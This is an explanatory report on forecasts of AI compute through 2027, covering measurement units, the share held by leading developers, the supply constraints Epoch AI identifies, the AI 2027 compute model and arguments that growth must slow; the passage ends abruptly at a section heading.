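# Forecasts of AI compute through 2027 and their effect on investment and valuation

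## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Compute is the processing work that trains AI models and then runs them. It requires specialised chips in data centres that take years to plan and build, so companies have to decide years ahead how much compute they will want. A compute forecast is an estimate of that future amount, and a great deal of spending depends on it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI compiles public data on AI hardware and is the source of many public estimates of compute, so published figures that agree often come from the same dataset.

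### Five units

Researchers describe a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it took, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The total gives the size of the job. It leaves open whether 10,000 chips worked for a year or 100,000 worked for five weeks. (FLOP/s, which looks much the same on the page, is a speed.)

The usual unit for quantities of chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, instead compares chips by their peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which is about 15,800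 trillion per second for an H100. The two methods usually agree, because halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's rate. Both use peak rates from specification sheets, and real workloads can run well below those rates.

Developers and utilities often measure AI compute in gigawatts, but the figure can cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (IT power), or the whole site including cooling (facility power). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of the chips it tracks at over 10 GW before overheads. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives about 30 GW for all the chips sold as of 2025, after multiplying their rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. That multiplier explains most of the difference between the two figures.

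Dollar figures are also hard to compare. A chip's price excludes the server, the network and the building, and a developer's rental bill is a different measure. Even chip prices can differ in what they include. Epoch AI values Nvidia's processors at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper by comparison.

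The last unit is the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes and providers charge for. The number of tokens a chip can serve depends on the model, the length of the request and the chip's memory, as well as its arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit processing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

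So a growth rate in one unit is a poor guide to growth in another. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the clearest case because it has published its own numbers. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave its capacity as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, a 9.5-fold rise. Over the same two years, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI went from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then 1.7 million, which is about 17-fold. Newer chips do more work per watt. (The 9.5 is also softer than it looks. If the company rounded each figure to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, the true multiple could lie anywhere from about 7 to 13.)

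### What counts

The stock is all the chips in existence, and additions are the chips sold or installed in a period. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during the year, which means that roughly 13 million of the 20 million were new. If sales in 2026 had only matched that, the stock would still have grown by two-thirds, to 33 million, even though chip makers' sales were flat. Old chips keep working, so an AI developer's capacity follows the stock, while a chip maker's revenue follows additions. The same growth in the stock could therefore be good news for an AI developer's shareholders and bad news for a chip maker's.

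A chip is not yet in use when its maker books the sale, because it may be in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 in early 2025. Because the market is growing so fast, adding a quarter to the assumed delay lowers the estimate of operating chips by a fifth or more. Of the 20 million H100e, 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 if the typical delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

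Using compute is also different from owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent nearly all of theirs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including or excluding the machines it uses for this can change the figure for OpenAI's compute by up to about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The final training run that produces a released model takes only part of a developer's compute. The rest goes to experiments and to inference (running finished models). OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and all research and development, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million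 on compute for research and training in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on compute for inference. A forecaster who knows a company's total compute therefore still has to guess how it will be split before predicting anything about the company's next model.

### Two identities

Most forecasts come down to one of two multiplications:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

a developer's compute = world stock × the developer's share

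Price-performance is the processing rate a dollar of hardware buys. For each quarter $Q$, Epoch AI calculates it across all the chips sold:

$$P_Q = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,Q}\, r_i\, b_i}{\sum_i n_{i,Q}\, c_i}$$

Here $n_{i,Q}$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold in the quarter, $r_i$ is that chip's peak rate, $b_i$ is the number of bits in each operation and $c_i$ is its price. The numerator is the total processing power sold, and the denominator is what buyers paid for it. The resulting processing power per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over a two-year forecast, that interval alone makes the high estimate about one and a half times the low one.

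The average also hides a lurch. Price-performance crept up at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. The quarterly spending figures in the same dataset add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 63%. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Multiply the two and the compute bought rose about 3.1-fold. A forecaster who had guessed the spending exactly but carried forward the 6% would have predicted 1.7-fold. (Epoch's newsletter of May 2026 put the growth in new installed compute at 2.7-fold, so even the past is only roughly known.)

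For training runs too, growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar gives growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts annual growth at 3.5-fold for training cost and 1.49-fold for performance per dollar. The product is 5.2, close to the 5-fold annual growth it reports for training compute. The match is partly luck, since the price-performance series starts in 2023 and the training-compute series in 2020. Training compute can grow faster than the computing power of chips sold, which grows about 2.5-fold a year, because developers can use a larger share of the world's chips for one training run and run it for longer.

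The second identity implies that a developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world's stock indefinitely, because its share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were about 11% of the operating stock at the end of 2025 if that stock was 16 million, and over 14% if it was 12 million. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute annually. If it continues to do so while the world's stock triples each year, its share will have to rise by a third every year.

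### From 1.9 gigawatts to a training run

To estimate how much training OpenAI could do with the compute it had at the end of 2025, we first need to decide what 1.9 GW refers to. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it means IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes power that way and partly because the other reading would imply surprisingly few chips. After small allowances for rounding and error, the median estimate is 1,950 MW.

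The next input is watts per chip. An H100 uses about 1,450 W, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 uses about 2,090 W but counts as 2.53 H100e, which makes 1,210 H100e per megawatt. The fleet's 1,950 MW would therefore amount to 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or 2.4 million if every chip were a GB200. OpenAI has not published its mix, so the model assumes that each year's purchases resembled Nvidia's sales for that year, shifted by a deployment delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

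As a cross-check, the same analysts estimated the 2025 figure from OpenAI's reported cloud spending ($16.3 billion that year) and market rental prices. They got 1.64 million, which is close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Estimated growth in 2025 is therefore 3.2-fold using spending and 4.5-fold using power.

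Now suppose that 20% of 1.7 million H100e work on a single run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak rate. For 16-bit arithmetic an H100's peak is half the 8-bit figure, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Then:

$$1.7\times10^{6} \times 0.20 \times 9.9\times10^{14} \times 0.40 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is more than twice the largest training run Epoch AI lists as known, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

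| Assumption changed | From | To | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 1.9 GW | IT power | facility power (up to 30% fewer chips) | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip estimate | 1.7 million | 1.25 million | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip estimate | 1.7 million | 2.19 million | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Share of chips on the run | 20% | 10% | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of chips on the run | 20% | 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Length | 100 days | 180 days | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
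| Fraction of peak achieved | 40% | 30% | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

The calculation above uses peak 16-bit performance, whereas the H100e count is based on 8-bit peaks. Major developers now train in 8-bit formats too, so 1.2 × 10²⁷ is a conservative estimate.

The assumptions also compound. The run shrinks to about 3 × 10²⁶ with 1.25 million chips, 10% of them on the run, and 30% of peak performance. It reaches 1.3 × 10²⁸, about forty times more, with 2.19 million chips, half of them on the run, 8-bit arithmetic and 180 days. Uncertainty about the number of chips accounts for less than a factor of two. Nearly all the rest depends on how OpenAI chooses to use its chips, which cannot be inferred from power data.

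### Who orders from whom

Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell to cloud owners, often through server manufacturers. Cloud owners (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave) rent capacity to AI developers. Developers sell subscriptions and tokens to customers. Google owns data centres, but also designs chips and develops models.

Forecasts move in the opposite direction. A developer estimates what its customers will want and signs a contract for capacity, and the cloud owner adds that contract to its building plan and orders chips based on the plan. The unit changes at nearly every step, from tokens to gigawatts to dollars to processors, which requires a conversion like the one above. Nvidia gave evidence of this chain in its annual report for the year to January 2026, where it told shareholders that one AI developer had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services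 from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes that developer to be OpenAI.

Sometimes the developer deals directly with the chip maker. In October 2025 OpenAI and AMD announced an agreement for roughly six gigawatts (GW) of computing power, as Fortune (2025) reported, and AMD's shares rose 24% that day. Six gigawatts was about three times the capacity OpenAI had in operation at the end of that year. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) restated a commitment from January 2025 to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029. "Secured" capacity is contracted or planned, so a total that adds it to capacity in operation is partly a forecast.

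The same compute also appears in several companies' accounts at different dates. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Colossus 1 was completed in 2025, so its chips were already included in Nvidia's past sales. The rent is a new cost for Anthropic and new revenue for SpaceX. A total for "AI spending" that adds up chip sales, data-centre budgets and developers' commitments therefore counts the same machines two or three times.

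Orders can also run ahead of need. Buyers who fear a shortage may take chips they cannot yet install to hold their place in the queue, although they cannot afford to do so for long. Friar wrote that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. Her solution is to use flexible contracts and release capital in tranches as demand appears. This protects OpenAI, but it is unclear how much of the risk the cloud owner has taken on instead.

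### Demand at what price?

The compute needed to serve a given set of users depends on how good a model they get and how fast it answers, so there is no single figure for how much compute the world will require in 2027. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the trade-off between speed and cost. Handling more requests together on a chip lowers the cost per token, because the requests share the chip's costs, but each user waits longer. Erdil's model searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing a language model among chips, within limits set by arithmetic, memory, network capacity and delay, to find the fastest generation available at each cost per token. This produces a curve of speed against cost, and a provider has to choose a point on it.

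Hardware testers face the same choice. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has to fix a target speed and response time before it can measure how many AI agents a system can support per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* cite premium-priced "fast modes" as proof that customers pay for speed. If such modes spread, the same number of tokens will need more chips.

Token forecasts also depend on model quality. To estimate how many tokens the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* assumes that they all run one model, Kimi K2.6. It projects that demand will outgrow supply if trends continue. The price of access to the best models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones, until demand matched supply. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% in 2026 by late May, so a demand forecast based on last year's usage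 assumes prices that are out of date.

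## The view that compute keeps growing on trend through 2027

The simplest forecast for 2027 is that AI compute will keep growing at the rate of the past few years. The case for this view depends on whether the supply chain can support that growth, a question two detailed models address. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) estimates the largest training run that physical supplies would allow by 2030 and compares it with the trend. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, April 2025) starts with the output of chip factories and traces the chips to the leading AI developer.

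### Four ceilings

In mid-2024 the largest training runs used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that figure was growing about 4x a year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated how large a run the supplies of power, chips and training data could each support in 2030. It also estimated the limit set by latency, the unavoidable delay as chips pass results to one another, which restricts how much training fits into a few months. It mostly did not address whether anyone would pay for such a run.

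Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it rises only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

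Would 6 GW be available? US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring them to 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI uses such as websites and ordinary cloud computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The analysts guessed that the largest AI company would hold a third of this and could put 80% of its holding into one run, which comes to 8 GW. That is enough, but the 30 GW is the difference between two bigger numbers and so is very sensitive to both. If data centres grew by only 10% a year, AI would get about 12 GW and the largest run 3 GW, half of what it needs. At 20% a year, the largest run could have about 16 GW. The final range for a run spread over several sites is accordingly wide, at 2 to 45 GW. (The central guess for AI also looks cautious now. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW.)

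Two manufacturing steps limited the supply of chips: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the production of that memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, expected demand to grow at the same rate. The analysts projected from these and other plans that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, while new chips would get 44% faster each year. In their median projection, one developer has 100 million H100e for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A training run on the trend line would need only about 20 million H100e.

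The data ceiling follows from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, by which a model trains most efficiently on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The compute $C$ that $D$ tokens can usefully absorb is therefore

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is below the trend. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, raising the limit to about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This addition is uncertain because it counts an image or a second of video as 22 tokens of text, and the analysts thought anything from 2 to 290 was possible.

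Latency allows the largest runs. A developer trains a model on batches of text one after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on batches of 60 million tokens, would need over 230 million batches. Finishing in nine months would leave about a tenth of a second for each batch, which is roughly the limit when the chips communicate as fast as they do within one server. Such a run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Signals take longer between servers, and allowing for this lowers the bottom of the range to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 15 times the trend.

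| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | time for batches to run in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run needs all of these inputs at once, so the tightest constraint limits its size. The analysts gave every input a range and linked those that would probably move together, such as growth in data-centre power and growth in chip output. The combined estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, in line with the existing trend. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. But they thought power supply would be easier to expand, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chip manufacturing and has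 added 100 GW before. They thought suppliers could do so again with three to five years' notice, although a new transmission line takes about ten years.

The same trend is much less demanding for 2027, when it puts the largest training run at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with no gain in efficiency since Llama 3.1, that run would need a little over 2 GW of power. Epoch AI estimated that the H100s due to ship in 2024 could have supported a run about twice that size if all of them had been used for it.

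The least well-supported input is the assumption that 80% of a company's compute goes into its largest training run. If inference needs as much compute each year as training took the year before, and training compute grows fourfold each year, then training gets four units out of every five. But a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), estimates that inference takes 60–80% of large developers' compute, and experiments need part of the rest.

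If only 20% goes into the largest run, the power ceiling for 2030 falls to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the trend. On the 2024 figures, the ceiling rises by about 2.3x a year (47% more power for AI, 28% more work per watt and 20% longer runs), while the trend rises 4x, so the two would meet around 2028. The trend would then hold through 2027 but not through 2030.

### The case as it stood in 2025

*AI in 2030* assumes by default that trends will continue, then looks for reasons they might break. It forecasts that training compute will grow 4–5x a year and reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is half the earlier figure, a difference of about six months at this growth rate. It lists the most likely causes of a break as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or AI taking over much of the research.

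They also answered a newer objection, that serving users will crowd out training. A better-trained model needs less inference to reach a given quality, and Epoch AI estimates that ten times the training compute cuts inference by about nine-tenths. A developer using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then get the same results with 10 for each. This gives developers a reason to expand both together as long as the tradeoff holds, though a developer whose customers are already waiting for capacity may still be reluctant to move compute from inference to training.

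Data looked like less of a problem than it had in 2024. Much of the growth in training now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model this way, and generated trillions of tokens from them. Money was a bigger uncertainty. The cluster for a 2030 training run would cost around $200 billion, which makes sense only if developers' revenue keeps growing at roughly its recent rate of 3x a year. The analysts could point to spending plans that already supported the trend to at least 2028.

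Perhaps the best argument for 2027 in particular, made in a footnote, is that training runs can outgrow the stock of chips for as long as their share of it is small. A frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was running. If runs grow 4.5x a year and the stock grows 2.3x, its recent rate, that share roughly doubles each year, to 5% in 2026, 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2028. The supply of chips would then limit the growth of runs near the end of the decade, or later if the stock grows 3.3x a year, the average since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. At that faster rate, a run on trend would need less than 5% of the world's chips in 2027.

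Much more than that is physically possible. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concludes that a unified national project could bring a training run of about the size forecast for 2030 forward to the end of 2027. So the limit in the next year or so depends more on who holds the chips than on how many exist. Dean's model covers how the chips are divided.

### From the factory to the leading developer

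Dean starts with chip efficiency, which he measures as performance per unit of chip area. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, in wide use by 2027, to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100. Rubin would also be about 2.4 times as large, so performance per unit of area would grow 2.5 times over three years, or 1.35x a year.

Dean expected the number of chips produced to grow about 1.65x a year. He expected factories to double their raw output of packaging and HBM every year, then reduced both growth rates by a factor of 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. AI chips had taken at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so he expected silicon wafers to limit production only after 2027, when they would slow its growth to about 1.25x a year.

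Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. This is the growth in annual production, but the total stock grows at about the same rate because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Dean forecasts that chip makers will produce 60 million H100e in 2027, more than the 40 million in existence at the start of that year.

Dean expects the leading developer's compute to grow faster than the world's total. He uses OpenAI as his example and estimates that it had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, some 5% of the world's AI compute. He expects the largest two or three developers to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027, as cloud owners build for them because their revenue is growing. Over the same period, he expects the share held by other American companies to fall from 23% to 11%, and the share held by users outside the United States and China to fall from 18% to 11%. In his forecast,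 the leader also starts building its own data centres in late 2026 and eventually spends about $90 billion to own 6% of the world's AI compute. The leader's share grows 1.5x a year and the world's stock grows 2.25x, so the leader's compute grows 3.4x a year, or about fortyfold in three years.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced (H100e) | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at year's end (H100e) | 40 million | 100 million |
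| World spending on AI data centres | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power for all AI data centres | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| Leader's average compute (H100e) | 4 million | 7 million in the first quarter, 15 million in the last |
| Leader's compute cost | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Leader's revenue | $45 billion | $140 billion |

All the compute the leader uses, most of it rented, draws about 10 GW by December 2027. Its compute bill grows more slowly than its compute because price-performance improves by about 1.4x a year, which turns 3.4x into 2.4x. (Another table in the same document has the bill at $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, which gives some idea of the precision here.)

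Dean derives the training runs of AI 2027's fictional leading company from this. Agent-0 takes 10²⁷ FLOP and finishes in May 2025. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ and finishes in February 2026, and Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ between April 2026 and March 2027. During the Agent-2 run, the world has an average of 38 million H100e. The leading company uses 14% of them and devotes 36% of its share to training the model, which comes to 1.9 million H100e. Running for a year at about 30% of their 16-bit peak, these perform roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

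Agent-2's training compute is about six times the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the 2024 trend implies for 2027. Part of this gap comes from the choice of starting point. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was already above the 2024 trend line, and two more years of growth at 4–5x per year would bring that to between 8 × 10²⁷ and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Dean's forecast is still above that range, and two forecasters who both expect the trend to continue can differ several-fold about the same year.

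### What depends on fast automation

AI 2027 is a story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and some parts of its compute forecast depend on this more than others. In his summary, Dean describes the forecasts of chip production and of who gets the chips as relatively informed and independent of the story. He calls the rest "far more conditional" on rapid progress. This includes how the leading AI company uses its chips, how many AI researchers it runs, and its training runs, finances and power. The summary is a safer guide than the labels on the individual sections, which mark everything as informed except the section on how the company uses its chips.

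In the conditional part of the forecast, the leader's research experiments grow from 14% of its compute to 35% during 2027, while training runs fall from 30% to 20% and customers' use from 20% to 13%. Another 6% runs AI researchers, with an average of 300,000 copies running at once in the first quarter and 600,000 in the last. By then, research is moving 2,000 times faster than it would without them. These changes add little to the supply of chips. Dean assumes that AI helps to design 2027's chips, and so raises their efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without that increase, the year's production would be about 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

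Fast automation of AI research makes the projected training runs smaller because it shifts chips from training to experiments. Agent-3 and Agent-4, which continue Agent-2's training, each add only about 10²⁸ FLOP. If AI research were not automated and the leading developer kept 40% of its compute on training, as in 2025, the amount added for Agent-4 would double.

A developer's 20% share of the world's chips depends on the revenue forecast, even though Dean puts the share in the half of the forecast he calls independent and the revenue in the other half. A developer without $140 billion of revenue would struggle to pay for $100 billion of compute, and then it could not take 20% of the world's chips. The revenue forecast extrapolates from OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and it requires customers to start paying for AI systems that do the job of a remote worker.

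### Which input matters most

A simplified version of the model shows how much each input affects the result. It starts with Dean's 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, between the roughly 20 million sold by then and the 16 million probably in operation. It then adds two years of production, growing 2.23x a year from his 11 million in 2025. The total is 97 million at the end of 2027, close to his 100 million, and a 20% share of that is 19.4 million. The table changes one input at a time. The ranges for production and for the share are those that Epoch AI's analysts considered plausible in 2024, and the range for efficiency is simply 0.1 either way.

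| Input | Dean's value | Range tried | Leader's compute, end of 2027 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip efficiency | 1.35x | 1.25x to 1.45x | 17.5 to 21.5 |
| Growth in chip production | 1.65x | 1.3x to 2x | 14 to 26 |
| Leader's share of the stock | 20% | 10% to 40% | 10 to 39 |

The leader's share matters most by far, because it could vary widely. Production growth has only two years left to compound, and much of the 2027 stock already exists or was due to be made in 2026 at any plausible growth rate. If OpenAI only kept the roughly 11% share it had at the end of 2025, it would finish 2027 with about 11 million H100e, a little over half of what the model projects for the leader.

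The size of a training run depends as much on the fraction of the leader's compute used for it as on the leader's total compute. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and only 4% for research experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. He also assumes that all the training compute goes into a single model. If the run used 10% of the leader's compute instead of 36%, Agent-2 would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, which is within a factor of two of the 2024 trend. The forecast of the leader's total compute is therefore better supported than the forecast of its largest training run.

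OpenAI's plans support the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the company's internal forecast for 2027 is capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power will have grown about 2.5x a year since the end of 2025. At 700 W per H100e, Dean's average for data centres in 2026, 12 GW would run about 17 million H100e, which is within his range of 15 to 20 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion in Dean's table. These are only plans, though, and they depend on the same revenue. Dean's power figures are the weaker part of the match, because OpenAI's chips drew about 1,100 W per H100e at the end of 2025 and his forecast requires the leader's average to fall to around 500 W two years later.

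### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since become less bullish about the end of the decade. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by other authors about Europe's place in AI, starts from the group's 2025 compute forecast, which it reports as 435 GW worldwide in 2030. It then assumes slower growth, in line with the group's forthcoming work, because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon wafers. In the scenario, growth in world AI compute slows from about 2.2x a year now to an expected 1.25x by 2031, when the total reaches about 370 GW. A draft of the page put the group's revised forecast at 300 GW by 2030, but the published version omits that number.

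If the 300 GW figure is right, the cut is just under a third, or about half a year of growth at the present rate. Most of the cut falls after 2027. Dean had already expected wafer supply to slow chip production from 2028, so the revision strengthens an effect already in the original model and leaves his figures of 40 million and 100 million H100e roughly unchanged.

The story around the forecast has changed more. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it, whereas *AI 2027* had it arriving in the last quarter of 2027. Dean projected that in 2027 the leading developer would use a third of its compute for experiments and have hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. On the new timeline, both would come later. His projection of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 also has less support, because it relied on AI systems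 good enough to replace remote workers. A developer could still reach 15–20% of the world's chips that year, but it would have to pay for them with ordinary sales or investors' money.

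## The view that frontier compute growth must soon slow

In the trend forecasts for 2027, the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this can't go on for long. Once the leaders hold most of the world's AI compute, their compute can't grow faster than the total, and keeping up the recent pace would take more money than the economy is likely to provide.

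### Running out of other people's chips

You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but he guesses that their AI labs use only half of that, because the rest serves cloud customers and runs the systems that recommend posts and adverts. Together with xAI, these four developers were the five best supplied, and they probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the same five, published in September 2026, add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating stock if the stock was 16 million H100e, and 51% if it was only 12 million.

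Now suppose that two firms with 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. After $t$ years their share is

$$s(t) = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. At the end of 2027 it is only 36%, so on these numbers it would not reach the ceiling until after the period the forecasts cover.

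You calls this a naive illustration, and the dates do depend heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. It tripled in 2025, but the computing power of the chips sold has been growing about 2.5x a year, and AI 2027 forecasts 2.25x. If the developers' own compute quadruples every year, they reach 80% of the world's at these dates:

| Growth of world stock | OpenAI and Anthropic, starting at 20% | All five developers, starting at 38% |
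|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | late 2030 | mid-2028 |
| 2.5x a year | end of 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 2.25x a year | mid-2028 | spring 2027 |

The last column is probably too early, since there is little evidence on how fast Google's and Meta's labs have been growing. For OpenAI and Anthropic, quadrupling looks about right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, as You's rule of thumb assumes, their compute would be growing 5.2x and 3.9x a year.

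The remaining share may also be hard to get. Long contracts tie up much of it, and some of the chips that developers obtain come from one another. When Anthropic rented the roughly 300,000 H100e at xAI's Colossus 1, its share rose, but the combined share of the five developers did not change.

### What fourfold growth would cost after that

A developer whose share of world compute has stopped rising can quadruple its compute only if world compute also quadruples. For world compute to keep growing 4x a year, the amount added each year must also grow 4x, so spending must grow by a factor of 4 divided by the annual gain in price-performance. With the 1.49x gain of recent years, that factor is 2.7. From You's starting figure of perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2027, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth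 of present world output.

Even if chips' performance per dollar improved by 91% every year, as it did in 2025, spending would still have to grow 2.1x a year to sustain the growth in compute. Gains that peak arithmetic performance doesn't capture, such as extra capacity to run AI agents, mostly benefit a developer's customers, and how much they help with training is less clear.

You's argument allows one exception, since compute growth could continue if AI speeds up economic growth enough to pay for it. Recent revenue figures make this less far-fetched than it was. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined annual revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. If that kept tripling each year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't forecast this,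 but they argue that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will reshape the whole economy. Which one happens depends partly on whether each new level of capability attracts many new customers or the market for AI becomes saturated.

Even if revenue kept tripling, it would fall short for a while. It would reach about $2.8 trillion by August 2029, roughly 40% of the $7 trillion that the fourfold path requires that year. Other AI companies' sales would add to this, but investors would still have to cover a gap of trillions of dollars.

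### Longer waits for larger clusters

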